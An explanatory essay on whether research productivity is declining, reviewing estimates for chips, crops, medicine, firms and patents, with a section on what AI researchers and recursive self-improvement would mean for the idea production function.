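# Is research productivity declining, and does human cognition limit the pace of technological progress?

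## What research productivity means and why the limits of human thought matter

In the economics of growth, research productivity is the rate at which technology improves divided by the amount of research that goes into improving it. It has been falling in the United States for most of a century. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years. But Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that American research effort has increased by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or slowed.

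Economists disagree about why. Earlier generations may have already made the easy discoveries. Research may yield ideas as readily as ever, but something else, such as regulation, weak competition or slow adoption, may keep them from turning into growth. Or part of the problem may be the researchers themselves, who think slowly, can hold only so much in mind, and train for decades before they contribute. This last possibility matters more now that AI systems have begun to do research, because the gain from handing research to machines depends on how much human limits were slowing it down.

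Research productivity is the amount of progress per unit of research effort. For a whole economy, progress usually means growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual stand-in for the level of technology. For a single technology, it can be a more concrete measure, such as growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Effort is the number of "effective researchers", calculated as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. A firm that spends $50 million on research when graduates earn $100,000 has 500 effective researchers, whether it hired 500 people or hired 300 and spent the rest on equipment. Bloom and colleagues divide by the wage because research budgets rise as an economy gets richer, so progress per dollar would fall even if a fixed number of people could sustain growth forever.

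### Three claims behind one phrase

People usually summarize the finding as "ideas are getting harder to find," but they use the phrase for at least three claims: each new idea takes more research to find, each idea adds less growth once found, and sustaining a constant percentage gain takes more and more research.

Suppose 100 researchers produce 50 ideas a year and the economy grows by 2 percent. A generation later, it takes 200 researchers to get the same growth. If those 200 still produce 50 ideas, each idea takes twice as many researchers as before. If they produce 100 ideas, each one takes the same number of researchers as before but adds half as much growth. Research productivity, measured as the ratio of growth to researchers, has halved in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

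Bloom and colleagues define one idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that this definition assumes a one-to-one link between ideas and growth, which should be tested. They use patents as a separate count of ideas and ask whether the average research dollar buys fewer patents, whether an extra dollar does, whether patenting has declined across firms at a given level of research, and whether the link from patents to growth has weakened. Their answer to all four questions is mostly no, though patents capture only some ideas.

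A comment on the Bloom paper, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark for whether ideas are getting "harder" to find. It is a natural benchmark to test because an influential family of growth models predicts that a constant number of researchers can deliver constant percentage growth. Missing it doesn't necessarily mean that progress is ending. A forum essay, *Draft for comment*, complains that readers from outside economics tend to read "stagnation" into a finding that growth takes more and more research effort.

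### The idea production function

The equation that links research to progress is the idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

A is the level of technology and S is research effort. The number α converts effort into growth, and it also includes the effects of whatever the equation leaves out, such as laboratory quality and patent law. The difficulty parameter, β, determines how fast research productivity falls as technology advances. The crowding parameter, λ, determines how much it helps to have more people working at the same time.

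Take 100 researchers, a technology level of 1 and growth of 2 percent a year, with λ equal to one (this makes α 0.0002). Now let technology double, and see what happens under different values of β:

| β | Growth with the same 100 researchers | Researchers needed to keep 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1.74% | 115 |
| 1 | 1% | 200 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 800 |

λ determines how much growth rises when the number of researchers doubles from its starting level. If λ is one, growth doubles to 4 percent. If λ is one half, growth rises only to 2.8 percent, because some of the new researchers duplicate existing work or are less good at it, and doubling growth would take 400 researchers. Bloom and colleagues set λ to one in their main results. They argue that their measure of effort already gives less weight to lower-paid researchers, and that a lower λ would shrink the measured decline in research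 productivity without reversing it. They also note that λ could exceed one if researchers make each other more productive.

Paul Romer's 1990 paper, *Endogenous Technological Change*, sets β at zero. In this model, existing knowledge raises researchers' output in exact proportion to its size, so discovery never gets harder in percentage terms. A country that doubles its research workforce therefore doubles its growth rate permanently, and a permanent research subsidy raises growth permanently. Romer considered whether research opportunities might run down but, as Fort and colleagues recall, saw "no evidence from recent history" for it.

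Research workforces grew many times over, but economic growth did not speed up with them. Charles Jones made this argument in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) and proposed a version of Romer's model that in effect allows β to be greater than zero. In *Growth*, Jones (1998) explains that with β at zero and a growing population, the original model makes the awkward prediction that the growth rate itself should grow exponentially.

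When β is above zero, steady growth needs a steadily growing research effort. In the long run, technology grows at λ × n / β, where n is the growth rate of that effort. If λ and β are both one, a research workforce that expands by 2 percent a year sustains 2 percent growth. If the workforce instead stays at 100 people, growth falls to 1 percent by the time technology has doubled, and to half a percent when it has doubled again. Technology still gains 0.02 every year, but the gains no longer compound. In this model, a research subsidy makes people richer than they would otherwise have been but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

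Some authors use φ = 1 − β in place of β. Their equation describes the absolute gain in technology each year, which is sometimes more revealing than the percentage gain. Past discoveries help today's researchers make bigger absolute gains when φ is positive and hinder them when it is negative. Jones's 2021 survey puts β at about 0.2 for computer chips, so φ is about 0.8: each researcher was adding more transistors than a predecessor had, but not enough to maintain the same percentage gain. For the whole American economy, the survey gives β of roughly 3 and φ of roughly −2, which would mean that even fixed absolute gains have become harder.

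Neither figure is observed directly, however. Economists infer β from the gap between research effort and growth, and Fort and colleagues object that if β can vary by industry or decade, some value will fit any gap. Changes in α, for example from a policy that made researchers less effective, could produce the same gap. So could growth in the number of products. In models such as Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects*, a larger economy has more products to improve, so the number of researchers per product need not rise, and β could be zero for every product even if the national figures suggest otherwise. Jones (1998) replies that this works only if the number of products grows at exactly the same rate as the population. Bloom and colleagues nevertheless studied individual technologies because of this possibility.

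### Where human minds come into the equation

There are several claims that human cognition limits progress. The idea production function has no term for human thought, so each claim has to be expressed through one of its other terms.

Slow thinking keeps α low. A researcher who took a day to work through what now takes a month would get more done with the same knowledge and colleagues. Limits of memory and abstraction also keep α low, but extra time might not make up for them, because some ideas may require holding more in mind at once than anyone can. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) doubts that enhanced biological brains could keep up with machines for long, because biological processing probably has a speed limit and the brain's architecture may impose other limits.

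A shortage of able people limits S. Some of this shortage has social causes. Jones asks in his survey how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women out of invention. Bringing those people into research would greatly increase research effort, but only once.

Long training differs from the other limits because its effect can be mistaken for β. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were older at their first patent and that research teams had grown. This is the burden of knowledge, meaning that the more that is known in a field, the more a newcomer must learn before adding to it. If that burden explains much of the decline in research productivity, the measured β partly reflects how slowly people learn, and a mind that could absorb a field's whole literature in an afternoon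 would face a lower β. Better schooling can't easily offset the burden. As Charles Jones notes, if each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, twenty years of it gives every generation the same advantage, which doesn't compound from one generation to the next.

Technological progress also faces limits that have nothing to do with human thought. A field trial of a new wheat takes a growing season, however clever its designer. Laboratories need instruments and money, and firms have to adopt an invention before it shows up in productivity figures. Fort and colleagues list regulation, market structure, climate and institutions among the things that could hold growth down even when ideas are plentiful. They also point to recent papers in which research labour and research equipment are complements, so a shortage of equipment makes ideas harder to find no matter how many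 researchers there are.

How much thinking matters therefore depends on what else a project needs. Suppose a project takes a year of thought followed by a year of experiments. Instant thought would cut it from two years to one, and no further improvement in thought would help. The usual statistics reveal little about this split because "effective researchers" combines spending on salaries and equipment. Research productivity could fall on this measure whether human thought is the main constraint or a minor one.

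### When the researcher is a machine

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round of progress comes faster than the last.

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", and according to Chalmers he expected it by 2000.

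Good's argument doesn't specify how big each step is or how long it takes. Chalmers identifies its key assumption as the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more capable than the one before, fifty generations multiply capability by about 117. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He still finds the proportionality thesis plausible, because small differences in ability among humans already seem to make large differences to what they can design.

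Greater speed can partly replace the greater intelligence in Good's version of the argument. Chalmers recounts an argument from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and, later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers themselves run on computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. Speed would become infinite at the end of year four if physical limits didn't intervene first. This argument shares Romer's assumption about β, because every doubling needs the same amount of work as the last. Historically, each doubling for chips has taken more work than the one before.

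Sceptics infer from that record that AI self-improvement will fizzle out because ideas get harder to find. On this view, AI is like any other technology, and each advance leaves a harder problem for the next system, which will be only somewhat better equipped to solve it. The argument has real evidence behind it, but from human workforces, whose size depends on births, schooling and budgets. If better AI amounts to more research effort, S rises because A has risen, which never happened with chips or wheat. A β above zero still makes each step harder, but whether the added effort outweighs the added difficulty depends largely on the returns ratio r, which is λ divided by β: the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

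The opposite inference is that humans are the slow part of research, so replacing them would speed everything up. The argument is that people may be poorly suited to research, with their slow brains and long educations, while software is easy to copy once it exists. This assumes that research is short of thought. Where experiments or money are scarcer, faster thinkers would spend most of their time waiting for them.

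Both inferences could turn out partly right. If machines that do the work of 1,000 researchers replaced the 100 in the earlier example, with λ and β still equal to one, growth would jump from 2 percent to 20 percent a year. It would fall to 10 percent once technology had doubled, and return to 2 percent once technology had improved tenfold. That tenfold improvement would take 45 years, instead of the 450 that the original 100 people would have needed. Growth would speed up greatly, but the effect would fade. For an explosion, better technology would have to keep increasing the amount of research the machines could do, fast enough to stay ahead of the rising difficulty.

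## Progress measured against research effort in chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

The most thorough measurements of research productivity come from Bloom and colleagues, in a 2017 working paper and a revised article published in 2020. For each technology, they divided a measure of its progress by an estimate of the research effort behind it. If a constant number of researchers can deliver constant percentage growth, as in Romer's model, this ratio should stay level, but it fell in almost every case they examined.

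### Turning budgets into researchers

Bloom and colleagues divide research budgets by the skilled wage to estimate the number of effective researchers. Adjusting only for inflation would overstate the growth in research effort, because wages have risen faster than prices. A laboratory that employs the same number of graduates for fifty years does no more research at the end, but its budget has grown even after inflation.

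The method still works when laboratories spend part of their money on equipment. In some growth models, an economy with a fixed population can keep progressing forever because it can afford more research equipment as it gets richer. Research spending divided by the wage stays constant in these models, so a steady fall in research productivity would contradict them too.

The weak point is the choice of wage, which Bloom and colleagues took to be the average income of American men with at least four years of college. The average graduate may have become less able as college expanded. If so, the series understates the rise in pay for a given level of ability and exaggerates the growth in research effort. They got similar results when they used GDP per person instead.

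### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues assumed that this rate held from 1971 to 2014. If growth slowed near the end of that period, research productivity would have fallen by more than they estimated.

The study measures effort as the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment worldwide, divided by the wage. Effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If we set effort at 1 in 1971, research productivity was 35 that year and a little under 2 (35 divided by 18) in 2014. It fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

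When λ is one in the idea production function, research productivity equals α × A^(−β), where A is the level of technology and β is the difficulty parameter. Each 1 percent rise in technology therefore lowers research productivity by β percent. Transistor counts rose by 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2.

The 18-fold figure depends on which research is counted. IBM and Toshiba made many things besides chips, and even at Intel, semiconductors fell from 75 percent of patents in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues scaled every firm's budget by the share of its patents in semiconductors, research productivity fell 8-fold. Under their broadest definition, it fell 26-fold. In the 2020 article, they also replaced transistor counts with the semiconductor industry's TFP growth and found falls of 5-fold to 13-fold.

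The research blog Nintil raises the possibility that the measured decline is due to Intel, or that some companies have become worse at research. Counting only Intel's research gives an extreme answer, a 347-fold fall in productivity. But Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so its budget had much more room to grow than the industry's. The industry-wide estimates largely avoid this problem, though they would look the same whether improvements had become harder to find or chip companies in general had become less efficient at research.

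### The American economy

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues compared average TFP growth in each decade with investment in "intellectual property products." This category in the national accounts is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Effort measured this way has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year.

In the 2017 version, research productivity fell 41-fold over the same period. Research effort grew 23-fold, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. The decline therefore mainly reflects an expansion of research that failed to speed up growth, and to a lesser extent a slowdown in growth. Research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered faster than research expanded.

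Research productivity falls by 5.3 percent a year according to the working paper's summary, which means it halves every 13 years. The 2020 article gives a decline of 5.1 percent a year, for a halving time closer to 14 years. Dividing 5.1 percent by annual TFP growth of about 1.5 percent gives a β of roughly 3.4.

### Crops

Agriculture has unusually good records of both research spending and results. Bloom and colleagues measured progress in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat by average yield per planted acre on American farms, after smoothing out the effects of weather. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Government and industry both did the research, and the paper measured their effort in two ways, first counting only seed research, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification, and then adding research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides.

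Research productivity fell most steeply for corn. Seed research grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 while the growth rate of yields more than halved, so productivity fell 52-fold. On the broader measure, research effort grew about 5-fold and productivity fell 12-fold.

Cotton is the exception. The growth rate of its yields nearly tripled, while research on seeds and crop protection, including pesticides, grew only 1.7-fold, so research productivity rose by 1.3 percent a year. But seed research alone grew almost 11-fold, and by that measure research productivity fell by 3.4 percent a year. Whether cotton became easier or harder to improve therefore depends on whether crop protection research is counted.

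Bloom and colleagues argue that worse farmland is unlikely to explain the falls in research productivity. Planting on poorer soil would reduce yields, but the total acreage of some crops has shrunk, and land quality would have had to deteriorate at an implausible, exponential rate. They found the same pattern in data for individual states. They measured yield per acre rather than per farmer because tractors and satellite navigation raise a farmer's output without any improvement in seeds.

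Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticize Bloom and colleagues for dividing each year's growth by the same year's research. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises yields over many later years and gradually loses its value. The delay alone wouldn't change the trend much. If effort grows at a steady 5 percent a year and takes 20 years to raise yields, we should divide today's growth by the effort of 20 years ago, which was smaller but also growing at 5 percent a year. Loss of value could matter more. When insects become resistant to a pesticide, a replacement may take years of research and only restore earlier yields. If a growing share of research goes into such replacements, growth per researcher falls even if new discoveries are no harder to make.

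### Medicine

American life expectancy at birth has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950, a steady gain that doesn't compound. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured medical progress in absolute amounts, first as the number of new drugs and then as years of life saved.

The number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each year showed little trend for decades, while the drug industry's research effort grew 9-fold from 1970 to 2014. Research productivity fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered as approvals rose. By 2014 it was a fifth of its 1970 level.

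Jack Scannell and colleagues described a longer version of this trend in 2012 and named it Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. They found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. The series from Bloom and colleagues fell almost as fast up to 2007, halving about every eleven years. In a 2020 follow-up, Scannell and other researchers reported that the decline had ended around 2010 and output per dollar had begun to rise.

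The recovery is a reason not to assume the earlier decline was inevitable. Drug counts are also a crude measure of ideas, since a cure and a slight improvement on an existing drug each count as one. If regulators ask for larger trials, each approval costs more, even when promising compounds are as easy to find as before.

Years of life saved are a more direct measure of what medicine aims to achieve. To calculate them, Bloom and colleagues multiplied the share of deaths that a disease causes by the average years of life lost per death from it and by the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes a quarter of deaths, each death from it takes an average of 12 years of life, and its death rate falls by 4 percent, the gain is 0.12 years per person, or 120 years per 1,000 people.

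"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical research by counting papers and clinical trials in PubMed, a database of medical literature, because research spending on each disease was hard to find. Between 1975 and 2006, the number of cancer papers grew 3.5-fold, and life-years saved per paper fell by a factor of only 1.2. The number of cancer trials grew 14-fold, and life-years saved per trial fell by a factor of almost 5. For heart disease, life-years saved per paper fell by a factor of 5 between 1968 and 2011, and life-years saved per trial fell by a factor of 25.

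The choice between counting papers and counting trials matters a lot, and neither is a good measure of effort. Scientists can write more papers about the same amount of work, and one trial may involve a hundred times as many patients as another. The cancer results also depend on the starting year, because research productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply. For each cancer trial, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder to find.

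### Firms in America and abroad

A few well-documented technologies might not represent the rest of the economy, so Bloom and colleagues also studied American firms listed on the stock market. They divided each firm's growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker by its research effort, and compared the results across decades. Of the 469 firms whose sales they could follow across three decades, about 12 percent improved their research productivity. The average for these firms, weighted by research effort, fell by 11.1 percent a year. Among 1,712 firms with two decades of data, 22 percent improved their research productivity.

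These figures are less reliable than the ones for chips or corn. A firm can increase its sales by advertising or by taking customers from a rival. Firms also tend to grow more slowly as they age, so growth in the same group of firms will slow somewhat over thirty years whatever happens to research. The main sample excluded decades in which a firm shrank, on the grounds that innovation doesn't cause negative growth. When Bloom and colleagues included those firms and counted any growth below 1 percent as 1 percent, the sample rose to 986 firms and the decline was still 10.3 percent a year.

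The 2020 article added census data on American manufacturers, where research productivity fell by 7.8 percent a year. Counting scientists directly, instead of dividing research spending by the wage, gives a decline of 6 percent a year. The conversion from spending to researchers therefore doesn't create the decline, though it may exaggerate it somewhat.

Boeing and Hünermund repeated the firm-level test in Germany and China. Their German data came from an innovation survey of nearly 65,000 firms covering 1992 to 2017, but only 1,121 firms had enough data to compare two consecutive decades. Research effort at those firms grew by 3.3 percent a year, and research productivity fell by 5.2 percent a year. They note that this decline is close to the one for the American economy as a whole. The decline was usually steeper among American listed firms, which would be a more direct comparison, but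 the German survey includes many small private companies that don't appear in stock-market data.

Research productivity fell much faster in China. Among 516 listed firms, it fell by 23.8 percent a year between 2001 and 2019, halving about every three years, while research effort grew by 21.9 percent a year. Comparing 2010–14 with 2015–19 gives a smaller decline of 7.3 percent a year. Boeing and Hünermund suggest that Chinese firms began by imitating foreign technology and had to invent more for themselves as they moved closer to the frontier. If so, much of the early decline came from firms running out of technology to copy rather than from discovery itself getting harder.

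*On the Decline of R&D Efficiency* (Miyagawa and Ishikawa, 2019) studied whole industries in Japan and found that research efficiency in manufacturing was still positive but lower in the second of two decades. *Declining R&D efficiency* (Miyagawa) also found lower efficiency in the 2010s than in the 2000s, even though Japan had maintained its research spending relative to GDP. Two decades is a short period for judging a long-run trend, but the direction is the same as in the other countries.

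### Why chips have the smallest β

The table gives the estimates from Bloom and colleagues. A negative annual change means research productivity fell. Bloom and colleagues don't report β for medicine because its value would depend on whether one counts drugs, years of life or something else.

| Area and measure of effort or growth | Period | Annual change in research productivity | Years to halve | β |
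|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 14 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
| Corn, seed and protection research | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 11 | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 9 | 6.3 |
| Soybeans, seed and protection research | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 16 | 3.8 |
| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 21 | 2.5 |
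| Cotton, seed and protection research | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | rising | −0.9 |
| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 | 6.8 |
| Wheat, seed and protection research | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 21 | 3.7 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | – |
| Cancer, papers | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | 116 | – |
| Cancer, trials | 1975–2006 | −5.1% | 14 | – |
| Breast cancer, papers | 1975–2006 | −6.8% | 10 | – |
| Breast cancer, trials | 1975–2006 | −10.1% | 7 | – |
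| Heart disease, papers | 1968–2011 | −3.7% | 19 | – |
| Heart disease, trials | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | – |
| Listed firms, sales | 3 decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |
| Listed firms, market value | 3 decades | −9.2% | 8 | 0.9 |
| Listed firms, employment | 3 decades | −14.5% | 5 | 1.8 |
| Listed firms, sales per worker | 3 decades | −4.5% | 15 | 1.1 |

The working paper's summary gives declines of 5.7 percent a year for cancer trials and 6.1 percent for breast cancer papers. The table instead uses 5.1 and 6.8 percent, the figures in the working paper's detailed results and the 2020 article.

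Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, yet chips have the lowest β of any technology that got harder to improve. β measures how much harder research becomes with each step of progress, while the annual decline also depends on how quickly the steps come. For chips, β is 0.2, so doubling the number of transistors raises the effort needed to keep up the pace by only about 15 percent. But transistor counts doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, which compounds to roughly the 18-fold increase in research effort over that period. For the whole economy, β is 3.4, so doubling TFP raises the required effort more than tenfold, but at 1.5 percent growth a doubling takes 46 years.

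Research productivity in chips therefore fell rapidly because chips improved rapidly, and the industry sustained that progress by spending more and more on research. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the industry was willing to do so because better chips are useful almost everywhere. A technology with a high β might show only a modest annual decline if it attracted little research and improved slowly.

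Comparing β across technologies is risky, however, because β depends on the unit used to measure progress, and corn yields, transistor counts and TFP have no common unit. If chip engineers counted transistors along one edge of a chip instead of across its whole surface, measured growth from the same research would be 17.5 percent a year instead of 35, and β would be 0.4.

These estimates also assume that λ is one. If λ were three quarters, β would be about three quarters as large, so the returns ratio r would stay at about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the American economy. Bloom and colleagues can therefore estimate, without knowing λ, how often research effort must double to sustain growth.

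### New products, missing research and spillovers

An OECD review of the debate found considerable agreement that a constant research effort hasn't produced constant percentage gains in the usual measures of technology. The disagreement is mostly about what to infer from that.

Every technology may run into diminishing returns while new technologies keep replacing the old ones. Steam power gave way to electricity, and later came semiconductors and gene editing. Someone who studied only steam engines would see research productivity fall sharply, even as researchers elsewhere in the economy kept finding new technologies to develop. The case studies can't settle whether this is happening, because only fairly old technologies have forty years of data.

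Bloom and colleagues answer with figures for the whole economy, which include the gains from new products. If new products made up for declining research productivity in old ones, a constant research effort should have been enough to keep the economy growing at a constant rate. Instead, effort grew 23-fold and growth slowed slightly. They concede that research on entirely new products may have stayed constant in size and as productive as ever, while all the extra researchers worked on improving existing products. They consider this unlikely, since they know of no growth model in which the number of researchers working on new products stays constant as the population grows, but they don't rule it out.

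Incomplete records of early research could also make research productivity seem to fall when it did not. If the chip figures left out most of the research done in 1971, effort would seem to have grown faster than it did. Bloom and colleagues tried to prevent this by including firms that are no longer prominent, such as Fairchild. Missing records could explain the whole 18-fold fall only if the figures left out about 94 percent of the research in 1971 and almost none in 2014.

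Spillovers from other fields are harder to measure. A discovery in materials science may improve chips without appearing in any chip company's budget. Leaving out such spillovers makes chip research look more productive than it is, but this could explain a measured decline only if spillovers were larger in the 1970s than later. Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence for that. Boeing and Hünermund acknowledge the same uncertainty about their own results.

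Errors in measuring progress would also have to be very large to explain the apparent decline in research productivity. In many of the cases, research effort doubled every 10 to 15 years. Constant research productivity would have required the true growth rate to double just as often. An economy growing at 2 percent a year in the 1930s would then have been growing at more than 30 percent a year well before 2000. Statisticians may well underestimate growth by a percentage point, but an error that large is implausible.

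### Constant percentages or constant amounts

Even if the measurements are accurate, constant percentage growth may be the wrong standard. The economist Brad DeLong, who wrote the Equitable Growth comment, questioned that standard soon after the working paper came out. He added that it's no surprise if each innovation does less for people's well-being now that they are so much richer.

Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that TFP grows by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If technology normally advances this way, the growth rate falls even though the yearly gain stays the same, so a falling rate doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong.

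But measuring progress in absolute amounts doesn't account for the growth in research effort. At 1.5 percent a year, American TFP roughly tripled over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, so research productivity still fell about 14-fold in absolute terms, compared with 41-fold in percentage terms. In the idea production function, a constant number of researchers produces constant amounts of progress when β is one. For the whole economy, β is estimated at more than three, which means a constant number of researchers would produce shrinking amounts.

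Measuring progress in absolute amounts reverses the result for chips, so the objection is decisive there. Transistor counts grew about 3 million-fold while research effort grew 18-fold, so each effective researcher in 2014 was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971. The objection also weakens the finding for the economy. It doesn't affect the finding for medicine, where the measures were already absolute amounts and still fell.

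### When growth isn't a measure of ideas

TFP also depends on things other than new technology. It rises when workers move from badly run firms to better ones, and obstacles such as regulation can hold it down. Bloom and colleagues accept that their aggregate series could be improved on these points, but they doubt that any reasonable adjustment would reverse the trend. They also suggest that established firms may have shifted towards "defensive" research, which protects their market position without improving their products much.

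The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. If obstacles in the economy mean that a given set of ideas now produces half the growth it would have produced in the 1930s, then research productivity, defined as ideas per researcher, has fallen about 20-fold instead of 41-fold, and β is lower too. Obstacles could explain the entire fall only if they prevented about 98 percent of the growth that today's ideas could otherwise deliver.

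This problem affects the chip and crop studies less because they count transistors and bushels. Testing the explanation for the whole economy requires a count of ideas that doesn't depend on growth, such as the number of patents.

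## Direct counts of ideas in patents and scientific papers

Dividing growth by research effort merges two steps. Researchers have to find ideas, and firms then have to turn those ideas into higher output. With a separate count of ideas, we can look at each step on its own:

growth per researcher = ideas per researcher × growth per idea

If researchers find good ideas as easily as ever but firms have become worse at using them, then researchers' thinking is not what has slowed growth, and faster or cleverer researchers would do little to restore it.

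Economists usually count patents, which come with a date, an owner and a written description of the invention. The nearest equivalents in science are papers and the citations between them.

### Patents per research dollar

Fort and colleagues matched American patents to Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 to 2021 to answer their four questions about whether ideas are getting harder to find. As in the national figures, research spending roughly tripled after inflation, while sales per worker grew no faster.

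Patents per research dollar, adjusted for inflation, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by 2012–16. Because some patents matter far more than others, Fort and colleagues also counted citations from other firms' patents, as well as "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Citations per dollar rose and then levelled off. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with personal computers and the internet and then fell, but ended above their initial level.

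Fort and colleagues adjusted spending only for prices. Dividing it by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, would show an even larger rise in patents per researcher.

The result is different for firms listed on the stock market, which many earlier studies relied on. Their patents per research dollar kept pace with those of other firms for about a decade, then dropped, ending the period below where they began, though their citations and breakthroughs per dollar still rose. Listed firms' share of American patents also fell, from 63 to 55 percent. Manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73 to 12 percent, while firms in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, produced 37 percent of them by the 2010s. A study that follows only listed firms or manufacturers therefore misses a growing part of American invention.

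Because an average may not show the effect of additional research, Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patenting changes when it increases its own research spending. They compared each firm with itself over time to estimate an elasticity, the percentage change in patents associated with a 1 percent change in research spending. The elasticity rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in 2012–16. A firm that doubled its research spending would have obtained about 20 percent more patents in the earlier period and about 39 percent more in the later one.

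These estimates don't prove that the extra research caused the extra patents, because a firm that finds a promising field may both spend more and patent more. But this effect could explain the rise in the elasticity only if it had grown stronger over the decades. The elasticity was also flat or rising in almost every case when Fort and colleagues replaced research spending with the payroll of firms' laboratories, the payroll of their professional and management offices, or their total payroll.

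The evidence is more mixed on whether patenting at a given level of research has declined across all firms. Fort and colleagues estimated this trend for 18 combinations of patent measures, research measures and groups of firms. They found a clear decline in only two, but one of those was the most direct, the number of patents at a given level of research spending. Total patents grew much more slowly than expected from the increase in spending alone. Fort and colleagues accept this as some support for the view that patents are getting harder to find.

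The rising elasticity may explain part of that decline. The trend in their equation describes a hypothetical firm with a single unit of research. When large research budgets become more effective relative to small ones, the estimate for that firm tends to fall even if typical firms patent as much as before.

### From patents to growth

The number of patents could also grow while each becomes less useful to the firm that owns it. Fort and colleagues tested this by comparing the growth of each firm's stock of patents with its growth in sales per worker over the same five years. Between 1977 and 1982, an extra 10 percentage points of growth in the patent stock was associated with an extra 1.2 points of growth in sales per worker. Between 2012 and 2017, it was associated with an extra 3.7 points. The link should have weakened if firms had been adding ever more trivial patents.

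What did weaken was the growth left over after accounting for patents and for each firm's size and age. This remainder rose until the early 1990s and then fell steadily, ending close to its level in the late 1970s. In a separate analysis of total sales, Fort and colleagues divided the growth of patenting firms into a part that their patents predict, a part that changes in employment predict, and everything else:

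| Period | Total sales growth | Predicted by patents | Predicted by employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | −5% | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12% | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27% | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 11% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15% | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 10% | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | −6% | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6% | 2 | 5 | −1 |

The last three columns are in percentage points and may not add up exactly because of rounding. The spike in 1987–92 is partly an artefact, since the Census Bureau only began surveying finance and insurance in 1992.

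Fort and colleagues emphasize that patents kept contributing to growth after 2007, while the contribution of other factors turned negative. That period includes the financial crisis, so some of the drop may have little to do with innovation. They suggest that firms may also be learning less from each other's ideas. Firms with more than 10,000 workers produced 59 percent of breakthroughs in the 1990s but about 70 percent by the 2010s, which could mean large firms have become better at keeping competitors from using their technology.

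But the contribution from patents didn't grow either, staying between 1 and 4 points every five years while research spending nearly tripled. By this measure, a research dollar now produces roughly two-thirds less growth through a firm's own patents.

Fort and colleagues offer several reasons. Invention is erratic, so a rise in research may take a long time to show up in growth. Many American firms now design products at home and make them abroad, and the Census figures leave out foreign sales. Most importantly, more patents a year don't necessarily mean faster percentage growth in the stock of patents.

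### Why more patents can go with a positive β

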